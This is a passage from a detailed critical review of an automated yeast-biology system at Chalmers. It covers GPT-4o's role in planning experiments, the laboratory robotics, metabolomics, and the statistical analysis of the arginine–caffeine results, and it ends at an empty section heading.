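The method's weakness is that a zero coefficient does not show that a compound is inert. In the earlier example with six invented strains, the stronger penalty hid a real difference in arginine, so arginine would have qualified as a negative control for lithium. A coefficient can also be zero because an overlapping rule already accounts for the link, or because the measurements of that amino acid are too noisy to reveal one.

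Even a true zero would describe the amount of alanine inside deletion strains, not the effect of adding alanine to the medium. Cells can break down added alanine and use its nitrogen to make other amino acids. The alanine controls often affected growth, and in two experiments they lowered the level of the amino acid being tested.

Another problem is that the zero applies to only one rule, while several rules may concern the same stressor. The follow-up experiment on aminoadipate and formic acid used proline as its negative control. The experiment's rule described strains with increased resistance to 10 mM formic acid. But a different rule, about strains with *decreased* resistance to formic acid, had already led the system to hypothesize that proline makes formic acid more harmful. Proline was therefore a poor candidate for a neutral comparison, although the measurements did not support that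 hypothesis.

A safer method would exclude any amino acid that the regression links to the stressor under any rule. It could also use the graph database to find compounds that had little effect in earlier experiments. Two controls on each plate would help, since they are unlikely to share the same unexpected effect, but they would leave fewer wells for replicates.

### Does the logic make GPT-4o more reliable?

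The researchers' main argument for the design is that logic gives the language model a "logical scaffold". Their wording has become more cautious. In the abstract of the first preprint, *Self-driven Biological Discovery through Automated Hypothesis Generation and Experimental Validation*, they promised fewer hallucinations (false statements that a language model presents as fact). In the abstract of the October 2025 revision, Brunnsåker and colleagues wrote that the design "reduces output incoherence". In the journal article, they claim better coherence and reliability, fewer "speculative outputs", and results that are easier to trace and audit.

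The system's design makes the claims about tracing and auditing largely true. Anyone who doubts the caffeine hypothesis can trace it back to a regression coefficient, then to a rule, and then to the records of individual deletion strains. Lotz and Wenzel (2026), in *Research with AI Agents*, conclude that agents are most efficient where people can check the result against a criterion set in advance, and that traceable combinations of validated modules can make checking easier. The Chalmers system fits both descriptions fairly well.

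Such a trail can help resolve discrepancies. According to the journal article, the negative control in the experiment on glutamate and formic acid was alanine, but the matching chart in Brunnsåker's thesis labels it as arginine in several places and as alanine in one. This could be a labelling mistake. The stored plan and dispensing instructions should show which amino acid the robot added, whereas in many laboratories the answer would depend on somebody's notebook.

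The article contains no experiment that tests whether the scaffold makes GPT-4o more reliable. Brunnsåker and colleagues do not compare the system with GPT-4o working without the scaffold. They also do not report how many drafts contained errors, how many JSON files failed their checks or how many plans the safety reviewer rejected. The thesis claims "many advantages over previously used methods", including Google's AI co-scientist, but the article reports no test of those methods on the same task.

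The laboratory results can't show how well GPT-4o plans experiments. If arginine makes caffeine more harmful, as predicted, the correct prediction is mainly due to the logic learner and the regression. If arginine doesn't help yeast in lithium, the regression may be wrong even if GPT-4o planned the experiment perfectly. People would have to grade the plans directly to judge GPT-4o.

A proper test would need at least three versions of the task. In the first, GPT-4o would receive the laboratory context and invent its own hypothesis. In the second, it would receive a hypothesis in plain English, such as "extra arginine makes caffeine more harmful to yeast". In the third, it would receive the logical rule, as it does now. Biologists could then count the errors in each set of plans without knowing which version produced it. The plain-English version matters because the benefit may come from giving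 GPT-4o a narrow task, with the logic adding little. It seems very plausible that a model makes fewer things up when its task is narrower, and a sentence from a biologist would narrow the task just as well as the logical rule.

Other groups run tests of this kind. *Cross-Disciplinary Knowledge Retrieval and Synthesis* (2025) describes a multi-agent system that combines knowledge from different sciences. Its developers tested it on standard sets of science questions and studied what affected its performance. Planning yeast experiments has no such standard test, so the Chalmers team would have had to create one.

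The scaffold also does not cover the biological mechanisms that GPT-4o suggested, which have no recorded source. The researchers made little use of these mechanisms but call them a promising avenue. A mechanism can be valuable because it leads to further predictions. For example, the researchers think that arginine and caffeine interact through TORC1, a group of proteins that controls growth in response to nutrients. (They do not credit this idea to GPT-4o.) Caffeine and the drug rapamycin both inhibit TORC1, so if the researchers are right, arginine might also change the effect of rapamycin. The system could test a suggestion like this as it would any other hypothesis, and the suggestion's uncertain origin would then matter much less.

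### Where did GPT-4o struggle?

Each of the nine hypotheses the researchers examined concerns a single stressor. During testing, GPT-4o "struggled somewhat" with hypotheses that combined several conditions. It got the direction of effects wrong and misread what the combination of conditions meant. Brunnsåker and colleagues give no examples of these errors.

An invented rule might be that strains that resist caffeine *and* are sensitive to lithium contain more proline than other strains. The records behind it would come from separate tests of the two chemicals, so the natural way to test the rule is to add proline to yeast in caffeine and, in other wells, to yeast in lithium. A planner that took "and" to mean that the chemicals should be mixed would test something else. It would also have to predict opposite results for the two chemicals in the same well.

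The directions themselves need only simple arithmetic. Let *s* be +1 if the strains have increased resistance to the stressor and −1 if they have decreased resistance. Let *c* be +1 if they contain more of the amino acid and −1 if they contain less. The predicted effect of adding the amino acid is then

change in resistance = *s* × *c*.

For lithium and arginine, this gives (−1) × (−1) = +1, so arginine should raise resistance. The invented rule about proline needs one multiplication for each chemical, and the results are +1 for caffeine and −1 for lithium.

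An ordinary script could do this without confusing the directions. The researchers accept that rule-based agents could have replaced the language model in some steps. They preferred GPT-4o because it let them build a prototype quickly, whereas rule-based agents take time and expertise to develop and test. It also helped connect the logic learner's abstract output to the practical details of an experiment. This is a good reason to use a language model in a prototype, but in a system meant to be reliable, it would make more sense for a script to work out the direction and for the language model to handle the doses and the explanation.

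GPT-4o's difficulty with combined conditions matters because the case for letting a machine choose experiments is strongest there. The scheme for recording hypotheses already allows several stressors at once, and the logic learner could in theory find such patterns, though it would need more computation. GPT-4o was therefore one of the obstacles to moving beyond simple hypotheses.

This may not be much of an obstacle now, since a current model would probably handle two stressors and a pair of minus signs well. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o is several generations behind the models of late 2026. In the article's introduction, the researchers describe language models as unreliable at best with formal languages and logical structures. That was a reasonable view of GPT-4o, but the leading models can now write long formal proofs that a computer checks line by line.

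The researchers suggest testing a newer model but did not do so. They also propose making the agents consult the knowledge graph directly, so that their reasoning has to fit the recorded facts. *Agentic Knowledge Graph Traversal in Protein-Protein Relation Grounding* (2026) investigates a similar idea by giving language-model agents several ways to explore a knowledge graph and measuring how well they match descriptions of interacting proteins to ontology terms.

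The Chalmers team could test a newer language model without growing any yeast, by sending it the prompts stored in the graph database and comparing its plans with the original ones.

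## How do the robots grow the yeast and measure its chemistry?

Each hypothesis gets its own plate, a plastic tray of small wells that each hold a separate yeast culture. GPT-4o's work ends with the JSON file. Ordinary scripts then pick out the variables, such as compounds and doses, and write instructions for each machine. This works because the plan already fits the interface of the laboratory's control software, as Brunnsåker and colleagues explained on their conference poster.

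The scripts turn one plan into four files.

| File | Where it goes | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Plate layout | The script that plans the dispensing | The mixture for each well |
| Dispensing scheme | The Hamilton liquid-handling robot | Where to draw up each liquid, where to release it, and how much |
| Control script | Eve | The length of the experiment and the plate reader's settings |
| Run list | The mass spectrometer | The order of the samples |

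### Filling the plate

The caffeine experiment would take up 80 wells, ten for each of its eight mixtures. A mixture's position on the plate can affect the result. Wells at the edge tend to lose more water through evaporation, so if all the caffeine wells were there, nobody could tell the effect of caffeine from the effect of drying out.

A program called PLAID chooses the layout by searching for an arrangement that satisfies constraints, such as spreading the copies of each mixture across the plate. In his thesis, Brunnsåker argues that such precautions are especially important in an automated loop because they help keep the system from pursuing statistically fragile experiments.

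The Hamilton robot then mixes the contents of each well from stock solutions. The volume of stock it needs is

volume of stock = final concentration × volume of the well / concentration of the stock.

In an invented example, a well holds 100 microlitres (µL) and the caffeine and arginine stocks are both 100 mM. A caffeine dose of 5 mM takes 5 µL of stock. An arginine dose of 0.1 mM would take only 0.1 µL, which is too little for most pipetting robots to dispense reliably, so it would need a weaker stock. Wells without caffeine need 5 µL of water instead, or their medium would be slightly more concentrated than in the other wells.

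All the compounds dissolve in sterile purified water, which keeps the chemistry simple but limits what the system can test. For example, rapamycin could help test the TORC1 idea, but it barely dissolves in water. To use it, the laboratory would need another solvent and extra wells to check that the solvent itself had no effect.

### Twenty hours in Eve

Besides ammonium sulphate, the growth medium contains 2 percent glucose, the vitamins and minerals that yeast needs, and ampicillin, an antibiotic that kills many bacteria but doesn't harm yeast. The medium has no amino acids, which limits the choice of strain. The common laboratory strain BY4741 cannot make methionine, leucine, histidine or uracil, so Bjurström, Gower and colleagues (2026) had to add all four to their medium in *Investigating uncharacterised genes in Saccharomyces cerevisiae using robot scientists*. Doing the same in the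 AI scientist's experiments would have put three extra amino acids in every well, including the untreated controls.

The team instead used a strain that can make all its own amino acids, from a collection built by Mülleder and colleagues. The strain lacks HO, a gene for an enzyme that lets yeast switch mating type, but these experiments don't depend on mating.

Laboratory software called Overlord runs the control script and coordinates Eve's robotics and instruments. The study by Bjurström and colleagues, which also used Eve, shows the likely routine. Their plates had 384 wells, each with 80 µL of culture at 30 °C. Every 20 minutes, the robots took the plate out of the incubator, shook it, removed the lid to let in air and put it in a plate reader. On the same schedule, the AI scientist's 20-hour runs would give about 60 readings per well.

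The reader measures optical density, here with orange light at a wavelength of 600 nanometres:

optical density = log₁₀(light sent in / light that gets through).

An optical density of 1 means that a tenth of the light gets through, and a density of 2 means a hundredth does. Yeast cells scatter light, so the density rises as they multiply. The measurement is quick and leaves the culture intact, but it can't distinguish living cells from dead ones, or more cells from larger cells.

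A script cleans the growth curves before anyone uses them. It first excludes and reports any well whose final density, total variation or area under the curve is more than 3 median absolute deviations (MADs) from the median. The MAD is the median of the wells' distances from their median. Suppose five wells finish at densities of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 3.0. The median is 1.2 and the distances from it are 0.2, 0.1, 0, 0.1 and 1.8, so the MAD is 0.1. The last well is 18 MADs from the median, so the script excludes it. The script presumably compares only wells with the same mixture, because otherwise a strong stressor would make every treated well an outlier.

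The script then subtracts the average reading of the three nearest blank wells to remove the background from the plate and the medium. Finally, it smooths the curve and calculates the area under it (AUC), which is used in the statistical test.

### Stopping the cells and opening them

At the end of the 20 hours, the robots have to work quickly to find out what is inside the cells, because a cell can use up and replace some of its metabolites within seconds. Taking the plate out of the incubator also changes the temperature and oxygen supply, and the cells may respond.

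The process has four steps.

1. Quenching. A liquid-handling robot called Bravo transfers the culture into an equal volume of methanol at −80 °C. The cold and the methanol slow the enzymes drastically.

2. Centrifugation. A centrifuge spins the plate for 10 minutes at 2,240 times the force of gravity. The cells collect at the bottom as a pellet, and the liquid above them goes to waste, along with the growth medium.

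3. Extraction. The Hamilton robot adds 150 µL of boiling 80 percent ethanol to each pellet and shakes the plate for two minutes on a block at 100 °C. The hot ethanol opens the cells, dissolves their metabolites and destroys the enzymes for good.

4. Filtration. Pressure pushes the liquid through a filter with pores 0.2 micrometres wide, less than a tenth of the width of a typical yeast cell. This removes debris that could block the mass spectrometer's injector.

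Mixing equal volumes of culture at 30 °C and methanol at −80 °C would cool the cells only to about −5 °C, judging by the heat capacities of water and methanol, or slightly warmer because the two liquids release heat as they mix. Some reactions may therefore continue slowly until the boiling ethanol is added. Cold methanol can also make yeast leak metabolites, which are then discarded with the liquid. Both problems affect every well, so they matter less for comparing wells than for measuring the exact amount of arginine in a cell.

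Leftover medium is a bigger concern for this study. Brunnsåker and colleagues describe going straight from centrifuging the cells to extraction, without washing the pellet. If some liquid clings to the cells, a little of the added amino acid could be mistaken for amino acid that accumulated inside them. However, even with 10 mM glutamate in the medium, the measured level did not clearly rise, so the amount left over was probably small, at least for glutamate.

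### How does the mass spectrometer identify a metabolite?

The extract from one well is a mixture of many metabolites. Most laboratories would first pass it through a liquid chromatography column, a tube of material that holds back some molecules longer than others. This works well but is slow, taking more than 10 minutes per sample in the study by Bjurström and colleagues.

The AI scientist uses a faster injector, the Agilent RapidFire. A vacuum pump draws a little sample from a well into a small loop of tubing, and the machine then washes it through a cartridge into the mass spectrometer. The cartridge holds on to molecules that mix well with water, such as amino acids. It separates the mixture less thoroughly than a long column would, so the later stages have to do more of the separating.

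The mass spectrometer measures the mass-to-charge ratio of each ion (charged particle). Ions with the same charge receive the same energy, so heavier ones fly more slowly. An ion with four times the mass takes twice as long to reach the detector.

The measurement is precise enough to separate some molecules that have almost the same mass. For example, lysine and glutamine both have a mass of about 146 units, but with an extra hydrogen ion attached, lysine has a mass-to-charge ratio of 147.113 and glutamine has one of 147.076. Leucine and isoleucine can't be separated by mass, because they consist of the same atoms in different arrangements.

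Ion mobility can help with such cases. Before the ions reach the mass analyser, an electric field pulls them through a tube of gas. A compact ion collides with fewer gas molecules than a sprawling one of the same mass and charge, and gets through sooner. The useful quantity is the collision cross-section (CCS), roughly the area that the ion presents to the gas. The standard calibration for this type of instrument is

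CCS = z(t − t₀) / (β√(m / (m + M))).

Here t is the arrival time, z is the ion's charge, m is its mass and M is the mass of a gas molecule. The term t₀ is the time the ion spends outside the tube, and β depends on the instrument's settings. An operator or a program can work out t₀ and β by measuring ions whose CCS is already known.

Each metabolite therefore has two identifying numbers, its mass-to-charge ratio and its CCS. Brunnsåker and colleagues took metabolites from Yeast9, the model of yeast metabolism, and looked up their CCS values in AllCCS, a public database. The team used predicted values for some common amino acid ions whose CCS nobody had measured. A poor prediction could make the software miss a metabolite or assign it the wrong peak. Ion mobility in a short tube also may not separate leucine from isoleucine, because their shapes are so similar.

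### Running the instrument without an operator

Mass spectrometers are difficult to automate because their manufacturers design them for people to operate. The RapidFire and the Agilent 6560 mass spectrometer have separate control computers, and the operator has to use windows, menus and buttons on both.

*AutonoMS* (Reder, Bjurström and colleagues, 2024) describes the software that solves this problem in the Chalmers laboratory. AutonoMS operates the manufacturer's programs through their windows, as a person would with a mouse. It runs on the mass spectrometer's computer and sends commands to the RapidFire's computer over a network. A person or another program can start it by supplying a table of samples. In the AI scientist, this table is the run list.

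Once the instrument has finished, AutonoMS splits the one long recording into a separate file for each well. The mass spectrometer sends overlapping packets of ions through the tube to increase its sensitivity, so the software has to separate their signals. It then calibrates the CCS values using the most recent injection of a tuning mixture whose ions have known CCS values.

Finally, a program called Skyline looks for peaks in the instrument's signal. The signal rises and falls as a metabolite passes through, and the area under this peak indicates how much of the metabolite there was. When Reder and colleagues tested five pure compounds, including arginine, the area was proportional to concentration over a thousandfold range.

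In the 2024 test, AutonoMS ran 368 yeast samples in 38 minutes, or about six seconds each. At that speed, all 976 injections in the AI scientist study would take about 1 hour and 40 minutes, compared with almost a week at 10 minutes each. They probably took longer than 1 hour and 40 minutes, because the AI scientist used the cartridge, which the 2024 test bypassed.

For a small set of pure compounds, the whole process took 25 minutes, compared with an hour using the manufacturer's workflow. That is about two-fifths of the time, although Reder and colleagues put it at about a quarter. More importantly, nobody had to sit at the instrument, though people still cleaned it and brought it the plates. In 2024, people also did the quenching and extraction by hand, but robots now do both for the experimental samples.

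### Cleaning the data

Metabolite measurements are noisy. A mass spectrometer can lose sensitivity during a long run, traces of one sample can carry over into the next, and a well may contain fewer cells than its neighbours. The run list includes two kinds of extra injection to detect these problems.

The quality-control samples all come from the reference strain grown under standard conditions. People prepare them by hand and store them at −80 °C. Since the samples should all be the same, a change in their signal must come from the instrument. If their arginine peak shrinks by 10 percent over a run, the arginine peaks in the experimental samples have probably shrunk too. The quality-control samples are run at regular intervals among the experimental samples, which are in random order. If all the caffeine samples came last, for example, a gradual loss of sensitivity could look like a difference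 between treatments.

The blanks contain only the extraction solvent. A peak that appears in a blank must come from the background or from an earlier sample.

After the run, the software cleans the data in six steps.

1. It removes failed injections. A sensor times each sip, and a sip of 600 milliseconds or more counts as too little sample, presumably because the loop never filled.

2. It removes any peak whose average area is below that of the blanks, and any that is missing from more than a third of the experimental samples.

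3. It keeps one peak per metabolite. The same molecule can form different ions, for example by picking up hydrogen or sodium. The software chooses the ion that varies least across the quality-control samples.

4. It corrects for differences in the overall amount of material.

5. It fills in missing values by predicting them from the other metabolites, using a machine-learning method called a random forest.

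6. It flags samples whose overall profile is unusual.

The fourth step matters a lot because the stressors change the number of cells. Lithium cut growth by about 85 percent, so a well with lithium yields much less of almost every metabolite. The software corrects for this with probabilistic quotient normalization. It divides each metabolite's level in a sample by its level in the quality-control samples, finds the median of these ratios, and divides all the levels in the sample by that median. The numbers below are invented.

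| Metabolite | Reference | Sample | Sample ÷ reference | Sample after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arginine | 100 | 150 | 1.5 | 300 |
| Glutamate | 200 | 100 | 0.5 | 200 |
| Lysine | 50 | 25 | 0.5 | 50 |
| Proline | 80 | 44 | 0.55 | 88 |
| Alanine | 40 | 20 | 0.5 | 40 |

The median ratio is 0.5, which suggests that the sample contains half as much cell material as the reference. Its measured arginine is 1.5 times the reference level, which becomes three times after correcting for the difference in cell material.

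The method assumes that most metabolites have not changed relative to the amount of cell material. If a stressor halved most of them in every cell, the software would correct for this as if there were fewer cells, which would hide the real decrease and make the unaffected metabolites appear to double. The risk is smaller when the system checks whether a supplement accumulated, because that check uses only wells without the stressor.

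The random forest that fills in missing values may overestimate them. A metabolite is often missing because there was too little of it to detect, but the random forest learns from samples in which the instrument did detect it. The software can also flag valid samples as unusual. It uses a boundary that should contain 95 percent of normal samples, along with a limit on how much of a sample's variation the statistical model leaves unexplained. If falling outside the boundary were enough to exclude a sample, the software would remove about 5 percent of normal samples even when nothing had gone wrong. A sample can also look unusual because the treatment had a strong effect.

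### How much data did the experiments produce?

The metabolomics dataset contains 976 injections, of which 336 are quality-control samples. It covers 52 conditions, which combine 21 nutrient compositions with 8 treatments (the seven stressors and no stressor).

Brunnsåker and colleagues give two descriptions of the number of replicates, which are separate wells with the same mixture. In one place they allow for "up to 10" per condition, and in another they report "a minimum of 10". The other figures suggest that both are right. Without the quality-control samples, there are 640 injections. The robots ran eight experiments, since the ninth hypothesis reused existing data, and

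8 plates × 8 mixtures × 10 wells = 640.

So each plate probably had exactly ten wells of each mixture. Eight plates with eight mixtures each would give 64 conditions, but some of these are the same. All eight plates include untreated yeast, which accounts for seven repeats, and two include 10 mM formic acid on its own, which accounts for one more. Another four repeats would bring the total down to 52. These are probably supplements without a stressor, such as the 10 mM glutamate on both the spermine plate and one of the formic acid plates. The same four repeats would also explain the number of nutrient compositions. One unsupplemented medium shared by all the plates and three supplemented media on each plate make 25, and removing the four repeats leaves 21.

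On this reading, each plate had at most ten wells of any mixture, and a mixture that appeared on two plates had 20 wells in total. These counts are from before cleaning, so the final analysis may include fewer.

Ten replicates average out much of the random variation between wells. They are less useful against errors that affect a whole plate, because each hypothesis had only one plate. If someone had prepared the caffeine stock at the wrong strength, all the caffeine wells would have had the same wrong dose. Repeating the experiment on another day with fresh stocks would be a stronger test than adding more wells.

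Unlike many datasets, this one includes growth and metabolite measurements for every individual culture. Bjurström and colleagues had to pool 96 wells to get enough material for one metabolite sample, which lost the differences between those wells. The AI scientist's data can show whether the cultures that grew best in formic acid also contained more of a particular metabolite. The follow-up experiment with aminoadipate depended on this kind of comparison.

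### What the measurements miss

The instrument detects only some of the metabolites in a cell, because some form ions poorly, others are too scarce, and others are missing from the reference library. Skyline also searches only for compounds on a list the user supplies, according to the AutonoMS documentation. In their 2024 test, Reder and colleagues compiled a panel of 35 yeast metabolites that they could detect and that had public CCS values. Bjurström and colleagues, using a different mass spectrometer, identified 14 of the 85 respiration-related metabolites they were interested in, and only 9 of those passed quality control.

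The instrument detects only some compounds, but this is not a serious problem for checking whether extra arginine gets into the cell, because amino acids are relatively easy to measure. It matters more for explaining the results. If glutamate makes spermine more harmful through another compound, the system can find that compound only if the instrument detects it. Brunnsåker warns that researchers may wrongly conclude that a pathway is inactive because they cannot detect its metabolites.

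The peak areas are also relative. They can show that one group of cells contains more arginine than another, but not how many millimoles either contains. A larger peak for arginine than for lysine does not necessarily mean that a cell has more arginine, since the two may form ions with different efficiency. Small peaks are particularly unreliable. In the AutonoMS test, repeated measurements became much less consistent once the peak area fell to around 10,000.

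Another limitation is that the metabolite data come from a single moment. Quenching kills the culture, so each well can provide only one sample, while the plate reader can follow the culture's growth throughout. Sampling metabolites at five time points would require five times as many wells.

A single time point can be misleading when cultures grow at different speeds. Yeast first ferments glucose into ethanol and then, when the glucose runs out, reorganizes its metabolism to live on the ethanol. After 20 hours, untreated yeast may have made this switch while yeast in lithium is still using glucose. A difference in their metabolites might then reflect the stage of growth rather than the direct effect of lithium. Bjurström and colleagues similarly acknowledge that they could not rule out differences in timing as the cause of some effects in their own study. Sampling each culture when it reached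 a certain density would help but would complicate the robots' schedule.

The same snapshot cannot show reaction rates (fluxes). Researchers usually estimate these by feeding cells a nutrient with a heavier form of carbon or nitrogen and tracking where the heavier atoms go. A mass spectrometer can detect these atoms, but the experiment would need different nutrients, a new analysis and probably several time points.

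The measurements also don't cover genes or proteins. Brunnsåker considers the reliance on one type of measurement a key limitation of the thesis, because important signals inside the cell may leave no clear trace in its metabolites. For example, the proposed explanation for the caffeine result involves TORC1, which works largely by attaching phosphate groups to proteins that the instrument does not measure. The instrument can show that arginine built up inside the cells, but testing whether TORC1 was involved would take a different experiment.

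## How does the system decide whether a hypothesis held up?

For each hypothesis, the robots produce about 80 growth curves and a matching set of metabolite measurements. In the caffeine experiment, arginine may make caffeine more harmful, as predicted, or the two may slow growth independently. The system distinguishes these possibilities mainly by running a regression on the growth data. Separate tests on the metabolite data check whether the added arginine got into the cells and whether the treatments changed the cells' chemistry in a recognizable way.

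Gower argues that even a hallucinated fact behind a hypothesis would do little harm, because "our oracle will always be the empirical data". This safeguard works only if the analysis of the data is sound.

### How does a growth curve become one number?

After subtracting the background, a script smooths each curve by replacing every reading with a value from a line fitted to the readings around it. It then calculates the area under the curve (AUC) with the trapezoidal rule, which joins neighbouring readings with straight lines and adds up the strips underneath:

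AUC = Σ (tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ) × (ODᵢ + ODᵢ₊₁) / 2.

Here ODᵢ is the optical density at time tᵢ. Densities of 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8 at hourly intervals give 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9.

A stressor can lower the AUC by delaying the start of growth, slowing the growth rate or reducing the final density. For example, low doses of caffeine mainly slow the rate, whereas the oxidizing chemical diamide first delays the start. Brunnsåker calls AUC "a holistic measure of growth dynamics", which is convenient when nobody knows in advance how a stressor will affect growth, but two cultures with quite different curves can have the same AUC. AUC still preserves more information than the method used for Adam, an earlier robot scientist. According to Aberystwyth University's *Procedure to automatically interpret trial results aaa*, software classified each of Adam's wells as "growth" or "no growth" and took the majority result among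 wells with the same treatment.

The script drops wells more than three median absolute deviations (MADs) from the median as outliers. This limit is strict, because in normally distributed data three MADs equal only about two standard deviations, and about 4 percent of valid wells lie beyond that. Some software first multiplies the MAD by 1.48, which would reduce the share to about 0.3 percent. The script applies the limit to three measures, so an 80-well experiment could lose between 3 and 10 valid wells. Losing them makes the remaining wells look more alike than they should and a significant result slightly easier to get.

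### What does the regression test?

The script fits this model to the wells in one experiment:

log(AUC) = b₀ + b₁T + b₂S + b₃TS + b₄N + b₅TN + error.

T is 1 in wells with the stressor and 0 in the others. S is the supplement concentration in mM. N is 1 in wells with the negative control and 0 in the others. The script estimates the coefficients, b₀ to b₅, from the data.

| Coefficient | Meaning in the caffeine experiment |
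|---|---|
| b₀ | Growth of untreated yeast |
| b₁ | Effect of caffeine alone |
| b₂ | Effect of arginine alone, per mM |
| b₃ | Interaction effect of arginine and caffeine, per mM |
| b₄ | Effect of alanine alone |
| b₅ | Interaction effect of alanine and caffeine |

Logarithms suit growth data because separate effects on growth tend to multiply. Suppose a stressor halves the AUC and a supplement cuts it by 20 percent. If they act independently, a culture with both should reach 0.5 × 0.8 = 40 percent of the untreated AUC. On a log scale the effects add, and b₃ measures any departure from the expected 40 percent.

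The system judges a hypothesis mainly by b₃ because the hypotheses are about resistance. Comparing the caffeine wells with and without arginine would not be enough. In the example above, the supplement has no effect on resistance to the stressor, but it lowers growth in the stressed cultures from 50 to 40 percent because it slows all yeast by a fifth.

The result can depend on whether the two effects are multiplied or added. If the losses were added, the expected growth would be 100 − 50 − 20 = 30 percent, and a measured value of 40 percent would look like protection. Geneticists face the same choice with double mutants, and in large yeast datasets multiplication predicts a double mutant's growth rate better than addition. The Chalmers team therefore follows convention by multiplying, although it applies the rule to AUC rather than growth rate.

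### How does the bootstrap work?

The script also uses a bootstrap to estimate how far each coefficient might be off because of random variation between wells. In its basic form, a bootstrap draws wells at random from the experiment, putting each one back before the next draw, until it has a new dataset of the original size. Some wells appear several times and others not at all. The script fits the regression to the new dataset and repeats the whole procedure 5,000 times.

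The middle 95 percent of the 5,000 values of b₃ give its confidence interval. The p-value depends on how many of the 5,000 values fall on the opposite side of zero from the estimate of b₃. If the estimate is negative but 50 of the 5,000 values are positive, the usual two-sided p-value is 2 × 50 / 5,000 = 0.02.

Brunnsåker and colleagues chose the bootstrap to allow for skewed data and unequal variation between groups. Standard regression formulas assume that all groups vary equally, which is unlikely here because the size of an error on the log scale depends on its percentage of the AUC. An error of 0.5 is only 5 percent of an AUC of 10, but it is 33 percent of an AUC of 1.5 in a heavily stressed culture.

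All 5,000 datasets come from the same plate, so the bootstrap cannot measure how much the result would vary between plates. Gower describes batch cultures, in which yeast grows in a fixed supply of medium, as very sensitive to small differences in starting conditions. The Chalmers experiments also used batch cultures, so results from other plates could fall outside the first plate's confidence interval more often than expected from the statistics.

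### What happened with arginine and caffeine?

For the experiment with arginine and caffeine, Brunnsåker and colleagues report these effects on AUC:

- Caffeine alone, at 5 mM: −53.4 percent (p < 0.001)
- Arginine alone: −2.5 percent per mM (p < 0.05)
- Interaction of arginine and caffeine: −19.0 percent per mM (p < 0.001)
- Interaction of alanine and caffeine, with 5 mM alanine: −31.6 percent (p < 0.01)

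The percentages probably come from exponentiating the coefficients, so that a coefficient b becomes a change of eᵇ − 1. If so, the 19 percent compounds with each additional mM, and the interaction at 5 mM is 0.81⁵ − 1 = −65 percent. Multiplying 19 by 5 would give −95 percent. The matching chart in Brunnsåker's thesis includes the effect at 5 mM, and its axis labels stop at −60 percent, which fits −65 much better than −95.

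The table below is a calculation from the published percentages, not a list of measured averages. Untreated yeast is 100 percent.

| Mixture | Growth predicted from the separate effects | Growth with the interaction included |
|---|---|---|
| Caffeine | 46.6% | 46.6% |
| Caffeine and 0.1 mM arginine | 46.5% | 45.5% |
| Caffeine and 5 mM arginine | 41% | 14% |

For the last row, the separate effects give 0.466 × 0.975⁵ ≈ 0.41, and the interaction lowers this to 0.41 × 0.81⁵ ≈ 0.14. Without caffeine, 5 mM arginine reduces growth by only about 12 percent. In caffeine, the same dose reduces it by about 69 percent, from 46.6 to 14 percent of untreated growth. This large effect would count as an interaction on either scale, since adding the separate losses would still leave about 35 percent of untreated growth.

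The slope of 19 percent per mM depends almost entirely on the wells with 5 mM arginine, because the other two doses, 0 and 0.1 mM, are so close together. Nobody tested 1 mM. If most of the effect is already present at that dose, the model underestimates it there.

### Is the effect specific to arginine?

Alanine also made caffeine more harmful. At 5 mM its interaction was −31.6 percent, compared with −65 percent for arginine, so on the log scale it was a little over a third as strong. Brunnsåker and colleagues treat alanine's smaller effect as confirmation that the intervention was specific. "Partly specific" would be more accurate, because some of arginine's effect may come from adding any amino acid.

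The article does not report a test of the difference between the two interactions (5b₃ − b₅ in the model). The script could calculate this difference in each of the 5,000 bootstrap datasets and count how often it changes sign. The article also gives no formal cut-off for specificity, but its verdicts on the first seven hypotheses fit the rule that the supplement must have an effect and the control's effect must be weaker or in the opposite direction.

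Alanine is also an imperfect control for arginine at the same concentration. An arginine molecule contains four nitrogen atoms to alanine's one, so the arginine wells received four times as much extra nitrogen. Arginine is also a base, so 5 mM would make the medium less acidic, which alanine would not do, unless the laboratory neutralized the arginine or used a salt such as arginine hydrochloride. A second, basic control such as lysine could help.

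### Did the arginine get into the cells?

The hypothesis concerns arginine inside the cells, so the system also compares the arginine peaks from wells with and without the supplement. It uses the Wilcoxon rank-sum test, which ranks all the measurements together and compares the two groups' ranks. In an invented example, wells without the supplement have peaks of 10, 12 and 15, and wells with it have peaks of 14, 20 and 90. The first group has ranks 1, 2 and 4, and the second has ranks 3, 5 and 6. The peak of 90 counts only as the highest value, so one extreme reading cannot determine the result.

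At the higher dose, arginine inside the cells increased significantly (p < 0.01), as the hypothesis required. This check is useful because a growth experiment alone would not show whether the supplement had accumulated.

The test covers only wells without the stressor, caffeine. It shows that yeast accumulates arginine under normal conditions, but caffeine might change how much arginine the cells take up or break down. The system also measured metabolites in the caffeine wells, so the researchers could run the same comparison there.

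The timing of the measurement is also a problem. In the graph database, according to Gower, "state 1 implies state 2" means that if the first state occurs, the second occurs later. But the mass spectrometer measures arginine only once, after 20 hours, at the end of the growth that the arginine is supposed to have affected, so the measurement cannot show that arginine built up before growth slowed.

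### Can the metabolites identify the treatment?

The last check uses all the measured metabolites together. Partial least-squares discriminant analysis (PLS-DA) searches for combinations of metabolites that best separate groups of samples. Each of the eight mixtures on a plate is one group. For example, one combination might give high weight to arginine and low weight to glutamate. The system uses five such combinations, called components.

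With enough metabolites, PLS-DA can find combinations that separate even random groups. Cross-validation guards against this by testing the model on samples that it did not use for fitting. The system then calculates an F1 score for each group:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

Precision is the share of samples assigned to a group that belong there, and recall is the share of the group's samples that the model finds. The F1 score combines the two, and the macro F1 score is the average F1 score over the eight groups, where 1 is perfect.

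Brunnsåker's thesis gives cross-validated scores of 0.48, 0.50 and 0.62 for three experiments, including the one with arginine and caffeine. Random guessing among eight groups of equal size would score about 0.125. The models do four to five times as well as that, which is good evidence that the treatments changed the cells' chemistry. But a score near 0.5 means the model misclassifies roughly half the samples, so the journal article's description of "high model reliability" is too generous for these three experiments.

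Some confusion is inevitable, because yeast with 0.1 mM arginine probably looks much like yeast with none. A model that could not tell those two mixtures apart, with or without caffeine, but identified the other four groups perfectly would average about 0.75. It would score about 0.5 on each of the four groups it confused and 1 on each of the others. All three published scores are lower, so the models probably confuse other groups too.

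PLS-DA does little to show whether a hypothesis is true, because the caffeine samples could differ clearly from the untreated ones even if arginine had no effect on caffeine resistance.

### How much can a significant interaction prove?

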